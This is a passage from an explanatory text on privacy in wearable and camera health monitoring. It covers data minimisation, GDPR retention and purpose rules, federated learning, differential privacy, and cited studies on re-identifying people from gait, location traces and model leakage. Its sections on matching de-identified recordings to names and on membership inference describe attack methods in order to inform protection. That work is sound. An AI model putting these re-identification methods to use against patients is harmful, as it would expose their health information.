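A measure applied early often protects the later points too, because an intruder cannot steal data that never reached the archive. Later measures do not protect the earlier points, so noise that protects the finished model does not help if someone copies the training file.

A hospital can also collect data in stages, starting with a few basic measurements and asking for more only when the model's prediction for a particular patient is uncertain. Most patients would then give less data than if the hospital asked everyone for the same data, though some would have to answer a second or third request.

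### One day of data from a wrist sensor

An accelerometer measures movement along three axes. If it takes 100 readings a second on each axis and stores each reading in two bytes, it produces 600 bytes a second. That is about 52 megabytes a day, or almost 19 gigabytes a year, for one patient.

The device could instead calculate summaries and send only those. Apple's research on wearables uses eight hourly measures of gait and mobility, including walking speed, step length and asymmetry. Eight two-byte numbers an hour make 384 bytes a day, which is 135,000 times less than the full recording. Alternatively, the device could send nothing until it detects a fall.

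| What the device sends | Amount per day | Care | Investigating a failure | Later research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading | About 52 MB | Supports any measure the therapist wants, once somebody has processed the data | Shows the seconds before and after a fall | Can answer questions nobody has asked yet |
| Hourly gait features | About 400 bytes | Shows her recovery over weeks, but arrives too late to call for help | May show that she stopped walking, but not how she fell | Limited to the measures the developers chose |
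| Fall alerts only | Usually nothing | Gets help, but tells the therapist nothing about her walking or weak arm | Leaves no trace of a fall that the device missed | Little more than a count of detected falls |

None of these three is right for every purpose. Her therapist wants to know whether she is walking more and using her left arm, so hourly features would be enough if they include arm movement. Her safety depends on an immediate alert. The wrist device can provide both if it analyses the full readings itself and sends only the results.

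That still leaves falls the detector misses, which a manufacturer most needs to study. A week of full readings takes up about 363 megabytes, which fits easily on a small memory chip. The device could therefore keep the last seven days, overwriting the oldest readings, and release a few minutes of data if the patient reports a fall. Ten minutes would come to 360 kilobytes. The stored week should be encrypted and under the patient's control, since otherwise anyone who picked up the device could read the most detailed record of her movements.

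Another way to collect less data is to take fewer readings. *Viveka* (2026) tests this on smartwatch recordings of everyday activities by keeping every second reading, which reduces the rate from 20 to 10 a second, and filling the gaps by interpolation. The model still recognised the activities with high accuracy. This suggests that a step counter does not need 100 readings a second, but the result may not hold for falls. The impact of a fall can be over in a fraction of a second, and at ten readings a second the sensor might miss its peak.

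Companies already discard most raw data for reasons unrelated to privacy. *LSM-2* (2025) describes a model trained on data from wearables with five sensors. It explains that storing the full signals would cost too much and drain the battery, so the developers used features calculated for each minute. A manufacturer that claims to need every reading from every patient should be able to explain why its product differs.

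### Location and cameras

Emergency services need a patient's location only during an emergency. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* describes a detector that follows this principle. The device continuously measures movement and changes in blood volume. If both suggest a cardiac arrest, it sounds or vibrates so that the wearer can cancel a false alarm. If the wearer doesn't respond, it sends an alert with their GPS position to the emergency dispatch centre.

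A fall detector could work the same way. GPS is slow to start and unreliable indoors, so the device might keep the last known position in its own memory and overwrite it every few minutes. The cardiac arrest article acknowledges a possible drawback, since continuous location data might reveal changes in movement patterns that help to predict an arrest. But prediction is a different purpose from sending an ambulance. A developer who wants to attempt it should first test it on volunteers rather than collect everyone's routes in case it works.

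Camera data is harder to minimise because a video records so much that is irrelevant to its purpose. Aslam and colleagues measured the effect of removing some of this information. They trained one model to detect unusual events in street scenes and another to recognise private attributes such as skin tone, gender and nudity in a separate set of videos. They then applied the same reductions to both sets. In the table, a detection score of 50 is no better than guessing, and a lower recognition score means more privacy.

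| Version of the video | Detecting unusual events (%) | Recognising private attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0 | 70.2 |
| Every fifth frame | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| People blurred | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| People blurred, every fifth frame | 73.9 | 61.4 |
| People masked out | 68.4 | 59.1 |
| Background removed | 50.6 | 68.2 |

In this study, removing the background to protect the privacy of someone's home made the detector useless and left the private attributes almost as recognisable as before. The researchers prefer blurring people and using only every fifth frame, but this lowers detection by nine points for a nine-point gain in privacy. That would be hard to justify in a hospital room, where a missed event may be a patient on the floor.

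A depth camera avoids part of the problem because it measures the distance to each point in view, producing a moving shape without skin colour or a normal picture of the face. That can be enough to tell whether someone is standing, sitting or lying on the floor. Depth data still show body shape and movement, and can reveal the layout of a home, as with the Sherbrooke wheelchair. The camera should therefore analyse each frame on the spot, discard it and send only a message such as "person on the floor".

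### How long to keep the data

Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, an organisation must delete or anonymise data that identify someone once it no longer needs the data for their purpose. It may keep them longer for research if it has suitable safeguards. The regulation sets no fixed period, but its preamble says organisations should set deadlines for deletion or regular review.

One retention period for everything would be either too short for care or too long for privacy. For the wrist sensor, a clinic and manufacturer might agree on a schedule like this:

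- Full readings: seven days on the device, then overwritten.
- Readings around a reported fall: until the investigation and any complaint are over.
- Location sent with an alert: until help has arrived and staff have reviewed the response.
- Hourly features: until the end of her rehabilitation, when the therapist puts a summary in her medical record.
- Research copy: until the date the study gave its participants.

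National law often requires hospitals to keep medical records for years, which is a reason to put only a summary of the sensor readings in them. If the therapist copies every hourly reading into the record, setting a short deadline for deleting the readings from the sensor company's cloud achieves little.

Safety investigations need an exception to automatic deletion. If data is deleted after seven days and a patient reports on the sixth that her detector missed a fall, the manufacturer has one day to save the evidence. Someone at the clinic must be able to stop the deletion of the few minutes around the fall without keeping the rest of the week. Deletion should also cover backups, and the manufacturer should check from time to time that the data is gone.

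### Federated learning

Training a model normally means bringing many patients' data together. Federated learning avoids this by sending the model to the data. With several hospitals, one round works as follows:

1. The company sends the current model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' recordings.
3. The hospitals send back the changes to the model's parameters, but no recordings.
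4. The company averages the results, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and starts the next round.

Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients get values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. Weighting each value by the hospital's share of the patients gives a new shared value of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. Training a real model repeats this calculation for every parameter over many rounds.

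The main benefit is that the company has no central archive of recordings to lose, sell or hand over. But the updates can still reveal users' data. The 2025 review by Staab and colleagues cites attacks in which a company could extract complete training examples by inspecting a single user's update. Developers therefore often encrypt the updates so that the company sees only their sum, and add noise to limit what the sum reveals.

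Where the model is trained also affects who receives the patient's data. Training on her own phone keeps her recordings there, but the phone must be able to handle the work. Training at the hospital reduces only what the outside company receives, and she still has to trust the hospital with all her recordings.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what an analysis releases. A procedure *A*, such as training a model, satisfies it if for any two datasets *X* and *X*′ that differ in a single row, and for any set of possible results *O*,

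Pr[*A*(*X*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*X*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

If *X* contains the stroke patient's row and *X*′ is the same dataset without it, the inequality limits how much more likely her participation can make any result. As with certified removal, a smaller ε means a stricter limit. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, her participation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. A small positive δ allows slight departures from the limit.

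Procedures meet this condition by adding random noise. If a clinic publishes how many of its patients fell each month, one patient can change each count by at most one, so the clinic can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which mostly produces small numbers, with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the published figure will be wrong by two on average. An error of that size hardly matters if 400 patients fell, but it makes the figure almost meaningless if only three did. To train a model this way, developers limit how far any one example can move the parameters at each step and add noise to the combined change.

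In continuous monitoring, how well differential privacy protects a patient depends on what counts as a row in the data. If each row is one day of readings, a patient who wears the sensor for a year contributes 365 rows. A daily ε of 0.1 can then add up to 36.5 for her whole record, which is practically no protection. A company that advertises differential privacy should therefore disclose whether its ε applies to a day or to a patient.

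The central form of differential privacy protects against someone using the finished model to find out whether a particular patient's data helped train it. It does not protect her from the hospital or company that collected the data. It also does not hide general patterns that the model learns. If the model learns that slow walking and a still left arm suggest a stroke, anyone who obtains her readings can use that pattern to infer that she may have had one, whether or not her data was used in training.

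In local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its data before sending anything, so the patient does not have to trust the collector. The noise usually makes the results much less accurate. This is a particular problem when the system is in use, because a patient wants a fall detector to respond to how she actually moved.

### Why neither technique satisfies the legal rule

Article 5(1)(c) allows an organisation to use only the data it needs for its purpose. An organisation may still break this rule if it uses federated learning, which changes where the data are held, or differential privacy, which limits how much the result reveals about one person. For example, a company could train a federated model on every patient's location when step counts would have worked just as well. Another could train with a very small ε but collect 52 megabytes a day from each patient and keep all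 the recordings.

Differential privacy can increase the pressure to collect data because, according to the 2025 review, a model trained with it needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Removing irrelevant attributes first reduces this conflict with data minimisation, because differentially private training works better without them. It therefore makes sense for developers to define the purpose, drop the data it doesn't require, and then process as much as possible on the device. Federated learning and differential privacy can protect what remains.

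The GDPR also requires a controller to be able to show that it complies. For each kind of data, the controller should record why the data is needed, which less detailed version it tested, how much worse the system performed with that version and who decided that the loss was too great. A patient or regulator could then challenge a specific decision, which they could not do if the privacy policy only named a technique for reducing data.

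### How much privacy the reductions buy

Reducing the size of a dataset does not reduce the risk to patients by the same proportion. Ganesh and colleagues removed about 80% of the data from 1,797 images of handwritten digits. An attacker who had the original images could still match nearly all of them to the reduced versions, because the few remaining pixels were enough to tell one image from another. Giving the attacker the originals makes this a demanding test. The result is still a warning for movement data, because the wrist sensor records almost 26 million readings a day and people can differ recognisably in how they walk.

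*C-AAE* (2025) describes a method for motion sensors that alters the signal to hide the wearer's identity while keeping the activity recognisable, then compresses the altered signal. The data became about 75% smaller, while re-identification accuracy fell by only 10–15%. The smaller file saves battery and storage, but it would be misleading to present the 75% as a measure of privacy.

Hourly summaries can also reveal personal information. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 27 hourly measures, including heart rate, activity and gait, from about 162,000 people who used Apple devices. The model could distinguish men from women almost perfectly and estimate age to within 3.7 years on average. Some of this accuracy is circular, because Apple's software uses age and sex to calculate certain measures. Even so, a clinic that receives hourly summaries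 holds health data and must protect them.

### The argument for collecting more

Many researchers would object that nobody knows in advance which medical data will be useful. If hospitals keep only what today's models need, they may throw away an early sign of disease that no one yet recognises. An outcome may also be so rare that only a very large dataset contains enough cases to study.

The Apple study offers some support for this. Erturk and colleagues compared how well their hourly data and recordings from the watch's optical pulse sensor identified 47 past diagnoses and medications. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, where 0.5 is guessing. The pulse recordings did better for 29 outcomes and the hourly data for 18. Combining the two was best for 42, so keeping only one kind of data to minimise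 collection would have reduced performance on those 42.

But the loss would often have been small. Where the combination was best, it beat the better single source by a median of 0.009. The gain was larger for some conditions. Adding hourly data to the pulse recordings raised the score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, by 0.034. Less detailed data were sometimes clearly better. The hourly measures explained 59% of the variation in how long people slept, while the pulse recordings explained only 11% because the watch took them just a few times a day.

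*Beyond the Clinic* (2025) also found that more detailed data does not always improve predictions. Simple summaries of wearable data predicted all ten health outcomes better, by an average of 4.4%, than a general-purpose model that processed the data as a time series. That model was not designed for health data, so a specialised one might do better. In the Apple study, a purpose-built model predicted 39 of the 47 outcomes better than simple weekly averages did, which suggests that developers can also summarise too much.

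The better reply to the objection is that collecting data to explore and collecting it to treat patients are different purposes. The participants in the Apple study had agreed to take part in research and could choose which types of data to share. A hospital can recruit volunteers on similar terms and record them in full detail. Staab and colleagues build their 2023 method around this idea. They collect a small, well-protected sample at full resolution, use it to find out how much detail the model needs, and then collect only the less detailed version from everyone else. The full-resolution sample is unavoidable because no one can show that a kind of data is unnecessary without first having it for at least some people.

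This works only if the volunteers resemble the patients who will use the device. Older adults were underrepresented among Apple's participants, and few studies of healthy watch owners will include many people with a weak left side. A small group may also have to wear sensors for months before enough falls occur, so a developer may need a larger and longer study for a fall detector than for a step counter. That would justify asking more stroke patients to volunteer, but not recording every wheelchair or wristband user indefinitely.

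Some information is still lost when patients send only hourly features. If researchers discover in five years that a slight change in wrist movement precedes a second stroke, they will not be able to look for it in these patients' existing records. They could, however, add the new measure to the device's software and look for it from then on.

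## Why movement data can identify a person after names are removed

A clinic that collects only the data it needs may still want to share some of it, for instance with researchers building a better fall detector. It will usually de-identify the data first, which means removing or changing identifiers to make it harder to tell whose data it is. Re-identification means working out whose data it is anyway. Movement data makes this easier than most people expect, because the file still contains the person's walk or route after their name is deleted.

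### From a patient number to a name

Suppose a hospital shares wrist recordings from its stroke patients, labelled only with patient numbers, together with their diagnoses and medicines. To re-identify one woman, somebody needs four things:

1. A de-identified trace: the hospital's recording of her wrist, with the medical details attached.
2. A second dataset with names: for example, recordings held by a fitness company with which she once opened an account.
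3. Features that stay stable: the rhythm of her steps, say, or how little her left arm swings.
4. A matching rule: compare the hospital's recording with everyone in the company's files and accept the closest one, provided it is close enough.

If the rule picks the right person, the company can put her name to a diagnosis she never gave it.

The name is often the hardest part of an identification to obtain. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for recognising that a pattern belongs to one individual without knowing who that is. For example, a researcher might notice that two nameless recordings come from the same woman but not know who she is. But an employer, an insurer or a sensor company may already hold the missing names, and a data leak could give them to anyone.

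*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports an early large test of this risk. It considers a case in which a health network shares de-identified records with an employer whose wellness programme has collected activity data from named staff. As a stand-in for such data, the researchers used hip sensor data from 14,451 people in NHANES, the US national health survey. They trained a model on each person's activity from Monday to Wednesday, then tested whether it could identify the same people from their activity on Thursday and Friday. In the 2003–2004 survey, it matched 94.9% of adults correctly.

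Most of that success came from each person's age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth, which the model used along with the movement data. These six facts alone identified 81.2% of the adults, while movement data alone identified 5.9%. Age, sex and movement data together identified 32%.

The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Both halves of the data came from the same week, and the demographic facts came from the same interview, so they agreed perfectly. A real employer and a real hospital might record someone's income or education differently. Even so, the 5.9% match rate represents about 280 of the 4,720 adults, while guessing would have matched roughly one. Replacing 20-minute totals with daily totals cut the match rate for activity alone to 0.2%, but a model that also used the demographic facts still matched 87%. Summarising sensor data therefore does little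 to protect patients if the hospital also publishes six such facts about each of them.

### High scores in small groups

Many studies report identifying people almost perfectly from their movement and other body signals. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies of data from wearables. Correct identification rates were typically 86–100%, and 1 to 300 seconds of recording could be enough.

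These figures show what is possible under favourable conditions. The review included only studies that had succeeded in identifying people, so we cannot use it to estimate how often attempts fail. Nearly all the studies had fewer than 100 participants, and the software chose from a complete list of them. Many also collected all their data in one session or over a short period.

Software identifies people by their walk much less accurately when it is tested on a session it did not learn from. For *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) recorded 199 people walking past eight kinds of sensor, including ordinary video, depth cameras, laser scanners, radar and Wi-Fi signals. Three or four months later, 64 of them returned for at least one more session. When the programs were trained and tested on walks from the same session, the best one for each sensor was more than 99% accurate, except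 with radar, where it exceeded 80%. When the test walks came from a session not used in training, no program exceeded 80% with any sensor, and radar and Wi-Fi did little better than chance.

Within one session, a person wears the same shoes and clothes and may be equally tired on every walk. Software can identify people accurately by learning these details instead of their gait. Accuracy drops between sessions, but it is unclear how much of that drop better software could prevent and how much reflects real changes in how people walk.

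*MultiGait* also weakens the privacy argument for depth cameras. Across sessions, programs often identified people better from depth recordings than from video, in some positions by more than ten percentage points. The programs used only outlines of the body, so showing faces gave video no advantage. A depth camera in a patient's bedroom may therefore capture enough of her outline and gait to identify her. The participants were 23 years old on average and could all walk without aids, so the results do not show how easily the software would recognise someone after a stroke.

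Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*, found a similar difference. They trained a general-purpose model on depth camera recordings of 3,414 adults in Israel, who walked on a treadmill, stood up from a chair and did other short tasks. The model turns each recording into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the movement. The researchers compared two embeddings *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

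cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. For 100 people who came back for another visit, the average similarity was 0.86 between recordings from the same session and 0.42 between recordings from different visits. For different people, it was close to zero. So part of a person's movement pattern lasts from one visit to the next, but much of what makes two recordings from the same day look alike does not. We can't tell from these averages how often a similarity of 0.42 would be enough to pick out the right person without also knowing how many strangers score as high.

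### Why accuracy falls in a crowd

The number of other people in the dataset matters as much as the quality of the matching. Suppose a matcher recognises the right person 95% of the time and wrongly matches any given other person 0.1% of the time. If the dataset contains *N* people, including the right person, the matcher will produce on average 0.95 true matches and (*N* − 1) × 0.001 false ones.

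| People searched | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 100 | About 1% |

A match is very probably correct when a matching program searches the records of 50 participants in a hospital study. When the same program searches the records of a city of 100,000 people, it produces about 100 false matches along with the true one, and its output doesn't show which match is true. If the person being sought is not in the dataset, every match is false.

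A large city offers less protection than it seems to, because a few ordinary facts can narrow the search to a small group, as in the row for 600 people. An attacker who knows that the woman is 67 can rule out men and everyone of a different age, which might leave about 600 of the 100,000. If the file also shows that she had a stroke and uses a powered wheelchair, only a handful may remain, and even a mediocre matcher works well on a group that small.

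*Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu, 2025) used real data to measure the effect of group size on identification. Participants wore a wrist sensor for up to a week of normal life, and software found the stretches of walking. For each second of walking, the researchers paired the acceleration at each moment with the acceleration 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 seconds earlier, and counted how often each combination occurred. The counts form a kind of image of the person's walk, with 144 squares for each of the three delays. The researchers then trained a separate model for each participant to tell that person's seconds of walking from everyone else's.

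Each participant contributed just three minutes of walking, and the researchers used a quarter of it for testing. They drew the test seconds at random from the whole week in one version of the test and from a later day in the other. The table shows how often the basic model's first guess was right.

| Number of people | Seconds drawn from the whole week | Test on a later day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 28% |
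| 1,000 | 37% | 11% |
| Everyone eligible | 9.7% of 13,367 | 0.03% of 10,770 |

The best variants raised the figures in the last row to 41% and 5.2%. The paper's abstract highlights that the correct person was in the top 1% of predictions 96% of the time. With 13,367 people, the top 1% is a list of about 134 candidates, and the 96% applies only to the easier test. On a later day, the correct person was in the top 1% in at most 32% of cases.

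It would be a mistake to call the data anonymous, even though an insurer could not responsibly act on a guess that is wrong 95% of the time. At a rate of 5.2%, the model correctly identified about 560 of 10,770 people, while random guessing would be expected to identify one. Anyone who knows the person's age and sex can also make a list of 134 much shorter.

More data would also make matching easier. In groups of 100, using 30 minutes of walking instead of three raised the later-day figure from 28% to 59%, and a wristband worn for a year could record far more than 30 minutes. Koffman and colleagues estimate that, once software has found the periods of walking, an ordinary computer could analyse three minutes of data from each of 15,000 people in 21 hours.

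The implications for stroke patients are less clear. The researchers excluded the 17% of participants with less than three minutes of detected walking, and a patient who walks only short distances indoors could easily be in that group. Her walk may also change from month to month as she recovers, so an old recording would match it poorly. But few people share her combination of a slow step and a still left arm. Until somebody tests this on patients, a hospital should not assume that figures from healthy volunteers overstate the risk.

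### Location traces

Identifying someone from a location trace rarely requires elaborate matching. The place where a wheelchair stays every night is probably its user's home, so the trace roughly reveals their address. A property register, or a neighbour who knows who lives there, can then link the trace to a name.

Even if the address is less precise, a few places together can still single her out. Suppose a town has 100,000 residents. Her trace shows only that she lives in a district of 500 people and goes to the stroke rehabilitation unit on Tuesday mornings, as 40 people in the town do. If those 40 patients were spread evenly across the town, we would expect 500 × 40 / 100,000 = 0.2 of them to live in her district. Probably no one else fits both facts, and a month-long trace contains many more such facts.

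In a 2013 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analysed 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location only to the nearest antenna and hour, but four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people. The study measured how distinctive their movements were. To identify someone, an attacker would still have to learn the four points from another source, such as dated photographs or a clinic's appointment list.

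Making the data coarser reduced uniqueness only slightly. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser reduced it by only about a fifth (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79). A company that rounds GPS positions to the nearest kilometre should test whether people can still be identified before calling the data anonymous. Releasing only counts, such as how many wheelchair users passed a broken lift, is much safer as long as the counts are not very small.

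Location data can also cause harm without identifying anyone by name. Na and colleagues mention reports from 2018 that activity trackers had revealed the locations of military sites. Maps of such data could also show where disabled people gather.

A patient who moves house and changes clinics breaks the link between her old routes and her new ones, but the move doesn't change her gait. Releasing gait and route data together is riskier than releasing either alone. If a research file stores both under the same patient number, anyone who finds her home from the routes also knows which gait is hers and could then look for it in other datasets. Researchers who need both kinds of data should store them under different numbers unless the study depends on linking them.

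### What the recordings reveal about health

Re-identification matters more when the movement data also reveals information about the person's health. The gait model built by Gabet and colleagues predicted 1,980 of 3,210 measures better than chance, including measures of body fat, sleep and blood tests. Its estimates correlated with the real values at about 0.9 for body mass index and about 0.7 for age.

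The researchers then checked whether gait improved predictions based on age, height, body mass index and abdominal fat. For men, it helped most with depression, glaucoma, insomnia, back pain and peptic ulcers. For women, the largest improvements included irritable bowel syndrome, peptic ulcers, psoriasis, headache, depression and diabetes. Gait also improved predictions of antidepressant use in both sexes. Patients who agree to be recorded standing up from a chair are unlikely to expect that the recording could help predict their illnesses or medication.

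These are statistical associations among mostly healthy volunteers, largely of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, who reported their own conditions. The model cannot diagnose depression from the way someone walks, and it may work less well in other populations or with other cameras.

Much simpler data also reveals health. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, trained a model called StepFM only on step counts and tested it on 21 conditions. They scored it by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

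| Condition | StepFM | Simple model with hand-picked features |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Heart failure | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Stroke | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Depression | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Step counts, which Wu and colleagues describe as privacy-preserving, reveal less than raw sensor recordings because they contain no fine detail of how someone walks. But a company that holds a customer's name and her step counts does not need to re-identify anybody, and the right-hand column shows that it does not need an advanced model either. Part of the performance may reflect age, because older people tend to walk less and have more strokes. That would make little difference to a patient whose insurer has guessed correctly, though it would matter to a doctor looking for a new diagnostic test.

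Suppose 40 of an insurer's 1,000 customers have had a stroke, and a model making such guesses flags 80% of them along with 30% of the others. It flags 32 people who have had a stroke and 288 who have not, so nine out of ten flags are wrong. Yet 10% of the flagged customers have had a stroke, compared with about 1% of the rest. The insurer could profit from that difference by charging all flagged customers more, including those wrongly flagged, without knowing which of them had had a stroke.

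### What a trained model can leak

A hospital might share a trained model instead of the recordings. This usually reveals much less about patients, but training can leave traces of individuals in the model's parameters. Attackers have two main ways of looking for these traces.

Membership inference is a way to find out whether a record was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the record, or one very like it. They run it through the model and compare the error with that of similar models trained without it. An unusually small error suggests that the record was in the training data. The attacker learns only this one fact, but if the hospital trained the model exclusively on stroke patients, it reveals that the person was diagnosed with a stroke.

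Membership inference is often weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested a strong version of the attack on language models with up to a billion parameters. It worked, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under realistic conditions. Those models were trained on enormous amounts of web text, whereas a clinical model trained repeatedly on the same few hundred patients has more opportunity to memorise them. An average score can also hide a few unusual patients who are easy to detect.

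In the other attack, extraction, an attacker tries to make the model reproduce its training data. Generative models, which produce new text, images or recordings, are especially vulnerable. In a 2025 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Salman Ul Hassan Dar and colleagues tested this risk in models that generate medical scans. They found that the models had memorised about 37% of the patients' training data, and that about 69% of the synthetic scans were copies of real ones. Hospitals sometimes propose synthetic data as a way to share information without exposing patients, so they should check for copies before releasing it. A fall detector that outputs only "fall" or "no fall" is far less able to reproduce anyone's recording.

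A model can correctly predict something private about a patient without having memorised it. A model that predicts diabetes because a patient takes insulin is using medical knowledge, but one that produces her exact, very rare diagnosis from her age and three unrelated laboratory results may be repeating her record. In 2025, Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues published tests that try to separate these cases in models trained on hospital records. How much an attacker needs to know also matters, because somebody who already has a dozen of her test results with their dates probably has access to her file.

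The embeddings a model produces for new patients, which are lists of numbers computed from their recordings, can also reveal identity. In the Israeli study, gait embeddings distinguished men from women almost perfectly, and two embeddings from the same person in one session were clearly more alike than embeddings from different people. Clinics may prefer to share embeddings because a person cannot read them or watch them like a video, but sharing them instead of the recordings leaves much of the re-identification problem in place.

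Differential privacy during training limits membership inference and training-data extraction, but it doesn't protect an embedding of a new patient's data. To protect that embedding, the clinic has to control who receives it, or compute the final result on the device and discard the rest.

### Splitting a dataset into open and controlled parts

A hospital that refused to share any movement data, on the grounds that every release carries some risk, would also harm patients. Models trained on healthy people work less well for people with Parkinson's disease, and there are few good recordings of patients in ordinary surroundings.

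*A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, Tonkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a more proportionate approach. The researchers invited 12 people with Parkinson's and 12 without to stay in a furnished house in pairs for five days. Participants wore a sensor on each wrist, and cameras filmed them in the shared rooms for part of the time. Software reduced the video to moving stick figures showing joint positions. The researchers then divided the data according to how easily it might identify someone.

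| | Open to anyone | Available to researchers who apply |
|---|---|---|
| Stick figures | Joint positions slightly altered | Full detail |
| Wrist sensor data | None | Recordings of each labelled movement |
| Age and clinical scores | For the group as a whole | For each person, in ranges |
| Labels, such as how long a turn took | Included | Included |

The participants had agreed that researchers could publish anonymised data openly and share pseudonymised data with other researchers. Earlier studies had shown that accelerometer recordings can identify people, so the team concluded that publishing the recordings openly would break that agreement.

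The team also had to balance privacy against usefulness within the open part. Hands and feet are the most identifying joints in a walking stick figure, but they also show whether a patient pushes herself up from a chair and how many steps she needs to turn around, which Parkinson's researchers want to know. So the team kept all the joints and shifted their positions slightly.

The method's effect on these recordings is the least certain part of the arrangement, because the unpublished work it came from tested it on more detailed data. The group was also very small, with only 24 people. Most participants came as couples, and the others as friends or as parent and child, so anyone who recognised one person would probably know who the other was. These are good reasons to require an application for the most detailed files, so that somebody can ask who wants them and why.

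Hallaj and colleagues point out that controlled access can exclude people outside recognised institutions, delay research and depend on a committee that may one day stop working. A stricter option is an enclave, a secure computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not take it away. Enclaves protect patients best, but they can be expensive, and they make it difficult to combine data from several studies.

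Hallaj and colleagues helped to design a middle way for AI-READI, an American diabetes study that plans to enrol 4,000 people and collects data from activity monitors, heart tracings and glucose sensors. Its public version omits sex, ethnicity, medicines and postcodes, among other things. Anyone who wants it must:

- log in through a system that verifies their identity, usually via a university
- accept a licence that forbids re-identification, passing the data on outside their institution and using models that memorise it
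- confirm the main rules word by word
- describe their project, which the study publishes with their name

Each user then receives files with a hidden watermark, so the study can trace a leaked copy to the person who downloaded it. Leaving out sex and ethnicity also removes two of the facts that made matching successful in the 2018 study, but it means researchers cannot use the public version to check whether a model works equally well for women and men.

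None of these measures makes re-identification impossible. A licence will not stop a criminal, and a watermark helps only after a leak. But they do deter companies and researchers with a reputation to lose, who are the more likely offenders. As with any release, the study team cannot recall data that people have already downloaded, so it tells participants that they can withdraw but that data already shared may remain in circulation.

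### When the data still counts as personal

Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remains personal data for the hospital that keeps the list of names, and for anyone else who can reconnect it with a patient by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient.

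For example, the Swedish region that registers Permobil wheelchairs in its own name knows who has each chair, so the chairs' records are personal data for the region. If a patient registers her chair in Permobil's app under her own name, the GDPR applies to the company's copy too.

Movement data complicates this test because the recording itself can be used to identify the person. A research group that deletes its list of names has not necessarily anonymised its gait files. It has to check whether it or any recipient has named recordings of the same people, how many people the files cover, and what other facts appear beside each recording. A file that nobody could match to a person in 2018 may become matchable with better software or after a data leak elsewhere, so the group should repeat the assessment before each new release.

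In the United States, HIPAA's Safe Harbor method requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, nearly all dates and most geographic detail below the level of a state, so a GPS trace could not pass. The list doesn't mention gait, but it ends with "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", which could arguably cover it. Na and colleagues note that their matching used nothing that Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. This is the better method for detailed movement data, provided the expert tests the files against a realistic group of people and a recording from another day.

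## Reuse of patient data for training, sale and surveillance

Once a hospital or company has a patient's recordings, it can reuse them at almost no cost. A stroke patient's wrist data, collected to guide her exercises, could also train a fall detector, help an insurer set prices or show the police where she was on a particular evening. De-identification makes some of these uses less risky, but it does not determine which are acceptable. European law addresses that question through purpose limitation, the rule that organisations may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for.

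### How purpose limitation works

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organisation must specify its purposes when it collects personal data. If it later wants to use the data for something else, it can ask for consent, rely on a law that permits the new use, or show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists what it must consider when judging compatibility:

- the link between the two purposes
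- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data are
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

Suppose a wheelchair manufacturer collects fault reports to repair chairs, then uses the reports to find out which motors wear out early. The purposes are closely related, users would expect the reuse, and it seems unlikely to harm them. Selling the users' routes to an advertiser meets almost none of these conditions. Training a model to predict strokes from the way people sit is harder to judge. It might help other patients, but few wheelchair users would expect it, and a prediction about them could reach an insurer.

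The GDPR treats reusing data for scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which it was collected, if the organisation has suitable safeguards. The organisation still needs an Article 9 condition to use health data. The regulation's preamble gives research a broad meaning that includes privately funded work, so a company can sometimes present product development as research.

HIPAA has no general rule of this kind, but it does require the patient's written authorisation for most marketing and for selling records. Once a hospital has de-identified the records by HIPAA's standards, HIPAA no longer restricts what the hospital does with them.

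### Who gains and who may be harmed

Secondary use is any use of a patient's data beyond that patient's own care. The table lists the main kinds. It also includes theft, which organisations don't intend but risk whenever they store data.

| Reuse | Who gains | Who may be harmed | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
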